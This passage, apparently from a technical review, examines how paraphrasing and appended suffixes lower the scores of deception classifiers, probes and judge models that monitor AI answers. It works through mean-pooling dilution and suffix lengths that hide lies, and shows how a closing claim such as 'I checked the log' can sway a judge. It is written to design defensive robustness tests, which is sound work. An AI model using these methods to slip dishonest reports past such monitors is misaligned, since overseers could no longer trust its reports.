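The classifier gave every invented story chosen for attack at least a 0.8 probability of being a lie, and every true one at most 0.2. It was therefore right about every original, so the lies it still caught are exactly the ones whose attacks failed. Its AUROC on these stories was 1 before the rewriting, and that is the right baseline for the AUROCs afterward, rather than 0.86, which describes the whole test set.

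Llama almost always failed to make truths look false. Psychologists expect accounts of real events to contain more sensory and contextual detail, and Pfründer and colleagues scored every text for such features. People raised this score by 0.81 when they wanted a lie to look true and lowered it by 2.96 when they wanted a truth to look false. Llama raised it by more than 2 points in both cases. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that a model trained to be helpful and honest may not have learned the cues that make human accounts look deceptive.

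A different attacker model might have made more truths look false. Llama was chosen from three candidates because it did best overall, but on true stories Alibaba's Qwen 3 lowered the classifier's confidence by 17 points on average, compared with about 10 for Llama.

### Why AUROC stayed at 0.77 while recall fell to 9%

Recall depends on the threshold, while AUROC depends only on whether lies score above truths. On average, Llama lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label by about 59 points for lies and 9 points for truths. For example, changes of this size would move a lie from a 90% to a 31% probability of being a lie, and a truth from 10% to 19%. The classifier would then label both as true, but the lie would still have the higher score.

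The invented scores below produce almost the same results as the real attack.

| Score after attack | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches one of the ten lies. The lie scores higher in 10 + 63 + 4 = 77 of the 100 pairs of one lie and one truth, so the AUROC is 0.77. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch eight of the ten lies and wrongly flag only one truth.

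In practice, a defender would have to choose that lower threshold before seeing the attack, and it would flag more truths in ordinary use. The ranking may have survived partly because each attack stopped as soon as the verdict flipped, before Llama could push the lie's score further down among the truths. An attacker who kept going might have lowered the AUROC as well.

People produced the lower AUROC of 0.59 because they both lowered the dishonesty scores of lies and raised those of truths. Few honest speakers try to look dishonest, so if the concern is hidden lies, it is more relevant to compare rewritten lies with unaltered truths.

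### How much a plain paraphrase does

As a control, Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase each of the same stories once, without mentioning deception or a classifier. After this paraphrase, 35.4% of the lies passed as true, compared with 53.8% at the first attempt when the prompt asked Llama to fool the classifier. About two-thirds of the first-attempt success rate therefore didn't depend on asking Llama to fool the classifier.

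Some of the 35.4% could be regression to the mean. The researchers selected stories with unusually high confidence scores, and such scores tend to become less extreme when the text changes. But they selected the true stories in the same way, and only 0.8% of those flipped after a plain paraphrase. It seems more likely that Llama's ordinary prose contains features that this classifier associates with truth. If so, the classifier could miss a lie without anyone intending to fool it, for example when someone has a language model tidy up or summarise a statement.

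The share of lies that passed rose from 53.8% at the first attempt to 90.6% within ten. The control doesn't show whether Llama learned from the feedback or just benefited from more tries. If every plain paraphrase had an independent 35.4% chance of success, about 99% of lies would pass at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.646¹⁰). The true figure would be lower because some stories are harder to disguise. A control with ten plain paraphrases of each story would be needed to separate the two explanations.

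### Rewrites aimed at one classifier

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used the same collection of stories to test whether an attacker needs to know the classifier. They had language models rewrite each of the 262 held-out lies once, without feedback, and left the 243 true stories unchanged. The two classifiers were a bag-of-words model, which counts words and short phrases, and a fine-tuned language model.

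For the rewrites aimed at the classifier, the prompt gave GPT-4o the type of classifier, the probability it assigned to the story being true, and the ten words or phrases that most influenced its output. Most of these were about time, such as "ago" and "week ago". The other rewrites were meant to convince human readers.

| Version of the lies | Accuracy, bag-of-words model | Accuracy, fine-tuned model |
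|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 78% |
| Rewritten to convince people, no guidance | 64% | 71% |
| Rewritten to convince people by adding details nobody can check | 65% | 77% |
| Rewritten for people who look for detail | 63% | Not tested |
| Aimed at the bag-of-words model | 51% | Not tested |

Kleinberg and colleagues report accuracy of 63–78% without a targeted attack. That range combines results from both classifiers, and the fine-tuned model reached 78% only on the original stories. The drop to 51% under a targeted attack was for the bag-of-words model only. Nobody targeted the fine-tuned model with rewrites, so its higher scores are not evidence that it would resist such an attack.

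Accuracy also understates how much the detection of lies fell, because it includes the true stories, which were the same in every condition. The bag-of-words model consistently recognised 46–47% of the true stories, while its recall on lies fell from 80% on the originals to 55% after the aimed rewrite. Both GPT-4o conditions changed the lies, so the gap between 63% and 51% accuracy supports the claim that aiming matters. The comparison can't separate the effects of the list of words, the confidence score and the description of the classifier.

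Validity looks better here than in many word-substitution attacks. Raters' average scores for how well each story followed from its summary were 3.89 for the original lies, 3.83 for those rewritten for people and 3.85 for those rewritten to target the classifier.

Rewriting only one class can widen the difference in length between the classes. Lies averaged 275 words before the targeted rewrite and 215 after it, while true stories averaged 311. Rewriting can also help a classifier. When GPT-4-turbo added uncheckable details to the lies, the fine-tuned model's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.85, perhaps because the rewritten texts had become recognisable.

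### What tests on human stories leave unknown

Both studies used stories that people wrote, so their results may not carry over to lies told by language models. People made up the invented stories for a writing task, and the classifiers learned how such stories differ from accounts of real memories. A language model doesn't draw on a remembered experience whether it truthfully says that the capital of Australia is Canberra or lies and says Sydney, so its answers may not contain the cues that separate these stories.

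Paraphrasing may affect a language model's lies differently from human stories. Llama made the human stories more polished, and the classifier seems to have associated polish with truth. A language model's lies are usually polished already, so another model's paraphrase might hardly change their score, or might raise it if the classifier had learned different cues.

The ModernBERT classifier transferred poorly even to other human lies. Pfründer and colleagues tested it on fake reviews, deceptive opinions, false statements about plans, and trial testimony, where its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.61. A rate such as 90.6% therefore applies only to one classifier on one kind of story. Neither study tested an activation probe or appended text, so a defender would need a separate test to learn how a suffix affects a deception classifier.

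### A suffix test for a defender

A company that uses a classifier to flag dishonest answers from its chatbot may want to know whether ordinary text at the end of an answer can hide a lie from the classifier. The test below requires no search and no access to the classifier's weights.

To collect the originals, the tester first establishes what the chatbot believes, then gathers one honest and one dishonest answer from it to each of 200 questions. Unlike Pfründer and colleagues, the tester should also include answers that the classifier misclassifies or only narrowly classifies correctly.

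The two groups should differ in honesty and as little else as possible. von Klinski and colleagues identify several confounders, including whether the model is playing a character, how likely the wording of the answer is, and whether the answer complies with an instruction. One older probe scored 0.899 on models' own lies but only 0.105 on the test for compliance, which suggests it relied heavily on compliance. If every dishonest answer in the suffix test followed an instruction to lie, the tester could be measuring how suffixes affect the detection of compliance rather than dishonesty.

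The tester writes suffixes of about 10, 40 and 160 tokens before seeing any of the classifier's verdicts. A short one might be "Let me know if you would like more detail." Longer ones can explain how to continue the conversation or change the format of the answer. None should mention the subject of the question, correct the answer or claim that the model checked it.

Each length needs several wordings, because small differences can matter. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it had lied. Changing the question to ask about honesty or truthfulness lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79, but the best wording varied by model. They retrained the probe for each wording, whereas a deployed classifier has to handle unfamiliar closings without retraining.

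**Length-matched controls.** A long closing might change the score because of what it says or just because it is long. The tester therefore also tests, for each closing, a filler that has the same number of tokens but asserts nothing, such as a repeated neutral word.

*Rift* (2026) used a similar control for a signal based on how many independent directions a model's activations span. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. The signal was 49% higher for lies before padding and 33% higher after. The AUROC was 1.000 both times and did not reflect this drop, which is a reason to record raw scores as well. The experiment covered only 20 facts and one small model. The lying prompts also contained role-play instructions, which padding did not control for, so the experiment does not establish that the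 remaining difference came from deception.

To score a classifier, the tester sets its threshold once, on text without suffixes, and keeps it fixed. The tester then adds every suffix to every original, both honest and dishonest. Some robustness tests change only one class. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of machine-written text, alters only the machine-written samples. In a suffix test, adding suffixes only to the dishonest samples would make the suffix itself a clue to dishonesty.

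Hollinsworth and colleagues followed a similar principle when they tested whether an earlier exchange in a conversation affected their probe. They compared lies with honest answers from the same condition, so both had the same kind of context. Natarajan and colleagues subtracted each probe's median score on a set of ordinary answers from its scores. The tester can do this with ordinary answers that have the same suffix, to see how much of a change in score is the same for all text.

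These invented results show how to read the test:

| Version | Lies flagged (of 200) | Honest answers flagged (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 170 | 10 |
| Closing, 10 tokens | 168 | 10 |
| Filler, 10 tokens | 167 | 9 |
| Closing, 40 tokens | 153 | 6 |
| Filler, 40 tokens | 155 | 6 |
| Closing, 160 tokens | 102 | 2 |
| Filler, 160 tokens | 136 | 3 |

At 40 tokens, the closing and the filler have nearly the same effect, so the words of the closing probably matter little. At 160 tokens, the closing hides 68 of the 170 lies the classifier had caught, an attack success rate of 40%, assuming no previously missed lie was then flagged. The filler hides 34, so length could account for about half of the loss, and the content or style of the closing for the rest. The classifier also flags fewer honest answers, which suggests the suffix lowers scores in general. Setting a new threshold on answers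 with similar closings might recover some of the lost recall.

With one version of each closing, the test produces 2,800 scored texts, but they come from only 200 questions. To calculate a confidence interval, the tester should resample whole questions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, keeping all versions of each question together. If a suffix hid none of the 170 lies, its true failure rate on similar lies could still be almost 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/170). The result would also be little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who searches for a suffix that works.

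**Data splits.** If developers use some of these texts to train the classifier or choose its threshold, all versions of an original have to stay in the same split. Otherwise the classifier can do well by recognising an answer it has already seen. If each of an answer's seven versions is assigned at random, with an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to testing, a version in the test set will have at least one sibling in the training set in all but about one in 15,600 cases (0.2⁶). The honest and dishonest answers to one question should also stay together, since they share a topic and much of their wording. Storing the original's identity and the type of change with every text, as *MGTEVAL* does, makes this easy to enforce.

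Some suffixes should also appear only in the test set. When Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier on misspelled texts from one attack, its accuracy under that attack rose from 23% to 45%. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack not used in training, rose only from 2% to 13%. A classifier trained on a handful of polite closings may likewise learn to ignore those closings and still fail on others.

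## How appended text changes a classifier's score

A suffix can lower a dishonesty score without altering a word of the answer. The mechanism depends on how the classifier combines the parts of its input into one score, and on whether the added text can change the activations at the original words.

### Cancellation in word-count classifiers

A linear word-count classifier gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of dishonest answers and negative if it is more typical of honest ones. The score is a constant *b* plus each word's weight *w*ᵢ times its count *x*ᵢ:

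score = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Appended words add their own terms to this sum. Suppose the words of a false answer contribute +2.3 and the constant is −0.8. The total is 1.5, which a logistic function converts to an 82% probability of dishonesty. If a polite closing contributes −1.8 and the other terms stay the same, the total falls to −0.3 and the probability to 43%, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% misses the lie.

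Spammers were exploiting this two decades ago. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words typical of legitimate email a spammer would have to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter, which weights words by how often they occur in spam and in legitimate mail, and the other was a maximum-entropy filter, which is a logistic regression. The table shows how many added words would let half of the blocked spam through. The ranges reflect different sources of words or different ways of choosing them.

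| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Words common in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Words chosen using the filter's verdicts | 29–59 | 9–20 |

Random words backfired because many spammers already padded their messages with them, so the filters had learned to associate them with spam. The same could happen with a deception classifier. If the lies in its training data often ended with an offer of further help, appending such an offer would raise the score.

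The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but less robust. At the same false-positive rate, it missed 31% less spam, but it gave some words much larger negative weights. Adding the word with the most negative weight would lower a typical blocked message's score by 63% of the amount needed to get it through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

The strongest word lists reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on messages containing these words, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test messages used words from the same lists, so the result doesn't show that the filters would resist a new list. Retraining works as a defence only if developers can retrain the filters faster than spammers find new words.

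Adding layers to the classifier doesn't necessarily prevent cancellation. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, study malware detectors whose input records which features a program contains. When the detector is an ordinary neural network, its first layer adds up one learned vector for each feature present, so added harmless features can outweigh malicious ones that are still there.

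### Dilution under mean pooling

Mean pooling averages a probe's token scores. Suppose a dishonest answer has 40 tokens with an average score of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. The probe flags the answer. Someone then adds 20 tokens with an average score of 0.1:

(40 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1) / (40 + 20) = 26/60 = 0.43

The probe now misses the lie, even though the original 40 tokens still average 0.6.

More generally, suppose the answer has *n* tokens whose scores average *a*, the suffix's token scores average *s*, and the threshold *t* lies between *a* and *s*. The overall score falls below the threshold once the suffix has more than *n*(*a* − *t*)/(*t* − *s*) tokens. In the example above, this is 10, so a suffix of 11 tokens is enough. A 400-token answer with the same average would need a suffix of more than 100 tokens.

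Dilution can work even when the added text doesn't look honest. Tokens averaging 0.45 would also hide the 40-token lie, but it would take more than 80 of them. A suffix averaging 0.5 or more cannot hide the lie, however long the suffix is.

The next table adds tokens averaging 0.1 to the same lie and to an honest answer of 40 tokens.

| Tokens added | Score of the lie | Score of the honest answer | Difference |
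|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

If every answer has the same suffix, a lower threshold can still separate the lie from the honest answer. If only some answers have a suffix, no single threshold works for all of them, because the lie with 160 added tokens has the same score as the honest answer with none.

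In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured a similar loss in classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the classifiers on short requests, on requests placed in very long prompts full of computer code, and on short requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each classifier missed.

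| Classifier | Short requests | Requests in long prompts | Requests with known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

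The long prompts contained different harmful requests from the short ones, and the code could come before or after the request. The rise from 13.7% to 99.1% therefore doesn't measure dilution alone, although it is what we would expect from dilution. The jailbreak results are harder to interpret because the published rates combine appended suffixes with other methods.

An attention probe takes a weighted average of token scores and learns to compute the weights from the activations. Each token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to a relevance score. Suppose one incriminating token has a relevance of 5 and every other token has a relevance of 0. The incriminating token then counts about 148 times as much as any other, which gives it 79% of the total weight in a 40-token answer and 72% after a 20-token suffix. With 900,000 other tokens, its share is less than 0.02%. An attention probe can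 therefore work despite a polite closing and still fail on a long prompt, unless training makes it separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply. For Kramár and colleagues, training on long prompts largely solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Taking the maximum token score instead of an average avoids dilution, because additional tokens cannot lower a maximum.

Dilution can also happen without an attacker. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations. The markers that separate chat turns made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes. These markers diluted the pooled signal, so the researchers excluded them.

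### Probes that read only the last token

Some probes use only the activation at the last token. Kumar chose the last token of the response because the model has fully committed to an honest or deceptive answer by that point. If someone adds a suffix, even a single token, a probe that still reads the last token of the whole text will read the end of the suffix instead of the end of the answer.

The new score can still depend on the original answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation contains compressed information from the tokens before it. The activation at the exclamation mark in "Happy to help with anything else!" might therefore carry some information about whether the preceding answer was false. But the probe learned its weights from activations at the ends of answers, and the same information may be encoded differently at the end of a closing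 line.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives some reason to expect appended text to cause problems for classifiers. The paper trained probes on the last token of each text, then used the same weights to score every token and took the maximum. This did worse than scoring only the last token in every comparison reported, and the paper concludes that weights learned at the last token don't transfer well to scoring every token. It did not test appended text, so it doesn't show how much a suffix would change the score.

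A probe that reads only the last token works best when the important difference is near the end of the text. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. The sycophantic and candid replies usually differed in the final content word, and a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject. A suffix would move the probe's reading away from that word. In their deception tests, a last-token logistic regression was unreliable even without a suffix, scoring 0.996 on data like its training set but only 0.571 on two other datasets combined.

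Appended text can change the position at which a classifier reads the model's activations. A developer can prevent this by recording where the model's answer ends and always reading there. This does not help if the model writes the added text itself, because that text is then part of the answer. If an outsider adds the text, it helps only if the addition leaves the activation at the recorded position unchanged.

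### Left-to-right and two-way attention

Language models combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, an attention layer scores how relevant the other tokens are, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The result feeds into the next layer.

Most models that generate text work from left to right, using a causal mask that sets the attention weight on all later tokens to zero. In the first layer, the activation at position *t* therefore depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. The second layer combines first-layer activations from those same positions, so its activation at *t* also depends only on tokens 1 to *t*, and the same is true of every later layer. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) states this result formally.

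Text after a finished answer therefore cannot change the activations at the answer's own tokens, apart from small rounding differences. In the mean-pooling example, the original 40 scores stay the same, and the average falls only because of the 20 new ones. A developer who knows where the answer ends can leave out the later tokens and recover the original score of 0.6.

A two-way encoder has no causal mask. *BERT* (2018) describes an encoder that uses both left and right context at every layer, so a suffix can change the activation at every token. Classifiers built on BERT usually read the activation at a special marker placed before the text. That activation would contain no information about the text in a left-to-right model, but in BERT it can reflect the whole input, including the suffix. The developer therefore has to remove the added text and run the encoder again, because ignoring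 the activations at the suffix doesn't undo its effect on the other activations.

A left-to-right model's causal mask stops a suffix from changing the activations of earlier text, but the model can lose this protection when developers turn it into a classifier. *Causal2Vec* (2025) notes that many developers remove the mask when they adapt such models to represent a whole text as one vector. It proposes keeping the mask and adding an extra token that a small two-way encoder computes from the full text. If this token comes first, a suffix can change it and, through it, every later activation.

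In ordinary causal attention, each token's key, a vector used to calculate its relevance to other tokens, stays fixed once computed. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a text-generation model that updates the keys of earlier tokens as new tokens arrive. Anyone using a probe on such a model would have to check whether the numbers the probe reads also change.

### Suffixes on the prompt

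A suffix on the user's prompt comes before the answer, so the causal mask does not stop it from changing the answer's activations. The model can use the suffix when it processes each later token.

| Where the suffix enters | What it can change in a left-to-right model | What it can change in a two-way encoder |
|---|---|---|
| After the finished answer | Nothing in the answer; only the added positions are new | Activations at every token |
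| On the prompt, before the answer | Activations throughout the answer, and the answer's wording | Activations at every token that the encoder receives |

A model's activations on an answer can change even when the wording of the answer doesn't. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes on 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The user's question and the model's answer were identical in both versions. Only the background information in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) differed, and it determined whether the answer was deceptive. The probes received activations only from the answer, yet four of the five separated the two versions with an AUROC above 0.95, so the system prompt must have changed those activations.

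A probe needs this dependence on context to detect lies that look the same as honest answers, but irrelevant context can also affect its scores. Kumar added instructions to the system prompt to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 without a style instruction to an average of 0.485 with one. The instructions also changed the answers' wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context on activations. In a separate experiment, a probe trained at a different layer without styled examples scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on the same styles, so the choice of layer may also explain much of the drop.

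When the suffix is appended to the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the average doesn't restore the original score. The tester would have to run the model again on the original prompt followed by the same answer. If the suffix changed what the model believed or intended, the new score would apply to a situation that never occurred.

### How much one word can change an attention layer

Where a suffix can affect other tokens, there remains the question of how large the effect can be. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, prove a result about changing a single word. They represent a text *X* as *n* vectors, one for each word, with *d* numbers in each. Word sensitivity is the largest relative change in a layer's output *φ* that a change to one word can cause:

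*S*(*X*) = sup ‖*φ*(*X*ⁱ(Δ)) − *φ*(*X*)‖ / ‖*φ*(*X*)‖

Here *X*ⁱ(Δ) is the text after adding a vector Δ to word *i*. The supremum (the least upper bound) is taken over every word and every Δ no longer than a word's own vector. A sensitivity of 0.1 means changing one word can alter the output by up to 10% of its size.

Bombari and Mondelli compare two kinds of layer with random weights. In a fully connected layer, where every number in the input feeds into every output, sensitivity is at most proportional to 1/√*n* with high probability, where *n* is the length of the text. Making the text four times as long halves this bound. Someone would have to change a fixed fraction of the words to keep the effect from vanishing in long texts.

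They prove that an attention layer's sensitivity stays above a positive constant as the text gets longer, again with high probability. The proof shows that some change to one word makes it highly relevant to a large share of the other words. Because attention weights depend exponentially on relevance, nearly all the weight for those words moves to the changed one, and their outputs become nearly copies of its vector, however long the text is.

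The theorem requires *d*/log⁴*d* to grow at least in proportion to *n*, so the text must be short relative to the number of dimensions. Bombari and Mondelli give BERT-Base, which has 768 dimensions and accepts up to 512 tokens, as an example where the dimensions outnumber the words. Models that accept million-token prompts can easily fail to meet this condition.

Several other assumptions limit what follows for suffixes:

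- The weights are random, while a classifier's weights come from training.
- The theorem covers one attention layer without a causal mask. With a mask, a changed word could affect only its own position and later ones.
- Δ can be any vector within the size limit, and there may be no real word that produces the required change.
- The result concerns replacing a word, whereas a suffix makes the text longer.
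- A large change in the layer's output need not change a verdict. A linear probe measures only one direction, and the change may occur mostly in others.

Bombari and Mondelli also tested a trained BERT-Base model on a text of about 200 tokens, changing the vector of the 42nd token so that it would attract attention. The activations changed a lot after the first layer, and the change grew in deeper layers. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to models with random weights, though the test used only one text and a constructed vector. Together, the proof and the test show that one word can have a large influence on an attention model even in a long text, but they don't show that an ordinary polite closing will.

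High sensitivity to single words is also useful. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, a model built on random fully connected features cannot learn to separate two texts that differ in one word. A deception classifier has to separate such texts when one word in a test log determines whether an agent's report is honest.

The theorem doesn't give the success rate of a real attack, but Kumar summarises research that found optimised suffixes can reduce probe recall to near zero.

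### Judge models

Kramár and colleagues use a language model as a judge by putting the text at the end of a fixed detection prompt and converting the model's reply into a verdict. A suffix can affect this verdict in two ways.

A judge model may treat appended text as evidence about the answer. If an agent's false report ends with "I checked the log before writing this", the judge may rate the report as more credible. Unlike with mean pooling, the size of the effect can't be predicted from the number of added words, because one relevant sentence can change the score more than several paragraphs of polite text.

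The judge may instead treat the suffix as an instruction, for example if it contains a request for a particular grade. Such a request provides no evidence about honesty, but it reaches the judge as text, just as the developer's instructions do. In an example from Bombari and Mondelli, the language model Llama 2 was given a negative film review and asked to reply "Yes" if the review was positive. It correctly replied "No", and when "positive" was changed to "negative", it correctly replied "Yes". A judge needs this sensitivity to follow the developer's instructions, but it also needs to distinguish them from instructions in the text it is grading.

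A suffix can affect the verdict even with left-to-right attention. It doesn't change the activations at the original answer, but the judge generates its verdict last and can use everything before it. Some prompts repeat the question after the text. Bajwa and Poesio do this when they ask a model whether the assistant in a dialogue was deceptive, and they compare its probabilities for "YES" and "NO" at the final position. Repeating the question puts the developer's words closest to the verdict, but the suffix is still part of the input.

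A judge can handle large amounts of irrelevant text better than a simple average can. In the cyberattack tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short requests and 6.1% of those in long prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite's miss rate rose from 11.4% to 55.4%. Known jailbreaks barely changed Flash's miss rate, but they are written to influence the model that answers the request, and a suffix written to influence the judge could have a different effect.

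## Why some deception features survive changes to the text

A suffix's effect on a classifier's score depends partly on which properties of the answer the classifier uses. Adding words can change the score of any classifier that relies on length. A polite closing doesn't change whether the model represents the answer as false, but it can still lower the score of a classifier that relies on this representation by diluting the signal.

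### Useful features and robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. An answer's length and a probe's score are both features. The paper rescales every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The label *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. For a deception classifier, we take +1 to mean dishonest.

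A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if a correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x′*)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The minimum covers every changed version *x′* that the threat model allows, where the threat model specifies what an attacker knows, wants and can change. If the average falls below 0, the feature is useful but non-robust, because the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

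Suppose lies in some dataset tend to be shorter than honest answers, and let *f* measure brevity. It averages 0.4 for lies (labelled +1) and −0.4 for honest answers (labelled −1), so with equal numbers of each its usefulness is 0.4. An attacker who can only append text can only lower *f*. If they can lower it by up to 1, the average for lies falls to −0.6. Lengthening honest answers would make them look more honest, so the attacker leaves them unchanged and they still contribute 0.4 (−1 × −0.4). Usefulness under attack is therefore (−0.6 + 0.4)/2 = −0.1, so brevity is non-robust.

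If a length limit prevents the attacker from lowering *f* by more than 0.5, the average is (−0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.15. The same feature is now robustly useful, so a claim of robustness has to specify the threat model. However, the typical lie now scores −0.1, which is on the honest side of zero, so a classifier with its threshold at zero would miss it.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any useful feature helps reduce errors on the training data. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this with small photographs. They assigned each picture a new label and changed its pixels slightly until a standard classifier gave that label. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged, so the new labels seemed wrong. A new classifier trained only on these pictures and labels still did well on ordinary test photographs. It had learned patterns that tiny changes can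 add or remove but that also predict the class in unaltered pictures.

In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier that was accurate on normal photographs and fairly resistant to attack. Changing the training data can therefore make a classifier more robust even when the training method stays the same.

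However, some successful attacks do not exploit a fragile but useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* acknowledges this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one set of weights. Removing every fragile cue from a deception classifier's training data would not rule out these bugs.

### Tone, length, hedging and intent

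Kumar suggests that probes trained on a narrow set of instructed lies rely on hedging, shorter answers and changes of tone to detect deception. In one of his examples, a model names the wrong Diana Ross single in an answer that opens with "Absolutely!" and praises her singing, while its honest answer gives only the title and the chart history.

| Cue | Effect of text added after the answer | Effect of an instruction to write in another style |
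|---|---|---|
| Tone | Shifts the overall tone but leaves the original sentences alone | Can replace the tone throughout |
| Length | Can only increase it | Can increase or reduce it |
| Hedging | Can add hedges but cannot remove any | Can add or remove hedges |
| Internal sign of intent to deceive | Unchanged at the answer's own tokens in a left-to-right model | Should survive if the model still intends to deceive |

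Whether a feature survives also depends on how the classifier measures it. If lies contain more hedges than honest answers, a classifier can use either the number of hedges or their share of all words. A suffix only adds words, so it can lower the share in a lie but not the number.

A sign of intent would be the most valuable cue, because under definitions that require intent, an answer without it isn't a lie, however deceptive it sounds. But researchers have no direct way to measure intent, so they can only check whether a probe's score rises and falls in the situations where they expect intent to.

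### An early case: contrast-consistent search

Researchers were looking for internal features that outlast changes to the text before they built today's deception probes. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe for truth without any labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. The probe gives each version a probability *p* of being true, and training minimises

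[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + [min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}]²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

In an early experiment, researchers trained these probes on ordinary questions, then tested them on prompts with misleading text added, such as a request for the incorrect answer. One addition reduced the accuracy of a question-answering model called UnifiedQA from 85% to 27%, but the probe's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. Across four kinds of addition, the probe's accuracy on this model never dropped below 67%.

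The result did not hold for another model, DeBERTa, where stating a wrong answer before the question pushed the accuracy of both the model and the probe below 31%. The experiment also measured whether answers were correct rather than whether they were deceptive. A wrong answer that a model was prompted to give may not be an attempt to mislead anyone.

### Eight writing styles and four sizes of Gemma

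Kumar tested deception probes on versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. He built three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers:

- Factual questions, which the model answered under an instruction either to be honest or to give a false answer.
- Role-play conversations in which a character has to deceive.
- Answers that contradict the model's estimated belief.

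He also planned a dataset of deliberate underperformance, but at most one example per model met his criteria. For each dataset and model, he trained a logistic regression at every layer and reported the best one outside the first 30% of layers. Probes in those early layers scored highly, so he suspected they were partly detecting the system prompt.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on factual questions with no change of style. The models then answered 200 questions in each of eight styles, once honestly and once deceptively, and the same probes were applied to these answers without retraining.

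| Model size | No style instruction | Highest style | Lowest style | Mean of eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.820 (formal academic) | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.865 (Shakespearean) | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.672 (pirate) | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.544 (pirate) | 0.429 (robotic) | 0.485 |

Kumar argues that the probes had learned small stylistic differences between honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models erase more of those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B but not the result for the 1B model, which follows style instructions least well but did worse than the 4B model.

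The results rule out the alternative explanation that probes just detect how uncertain the model is about its next word. The correlation between this uncertainty and the probe's score stayed between -0.454 and 0.454, and removing the influence of uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### How much style augmentation explains

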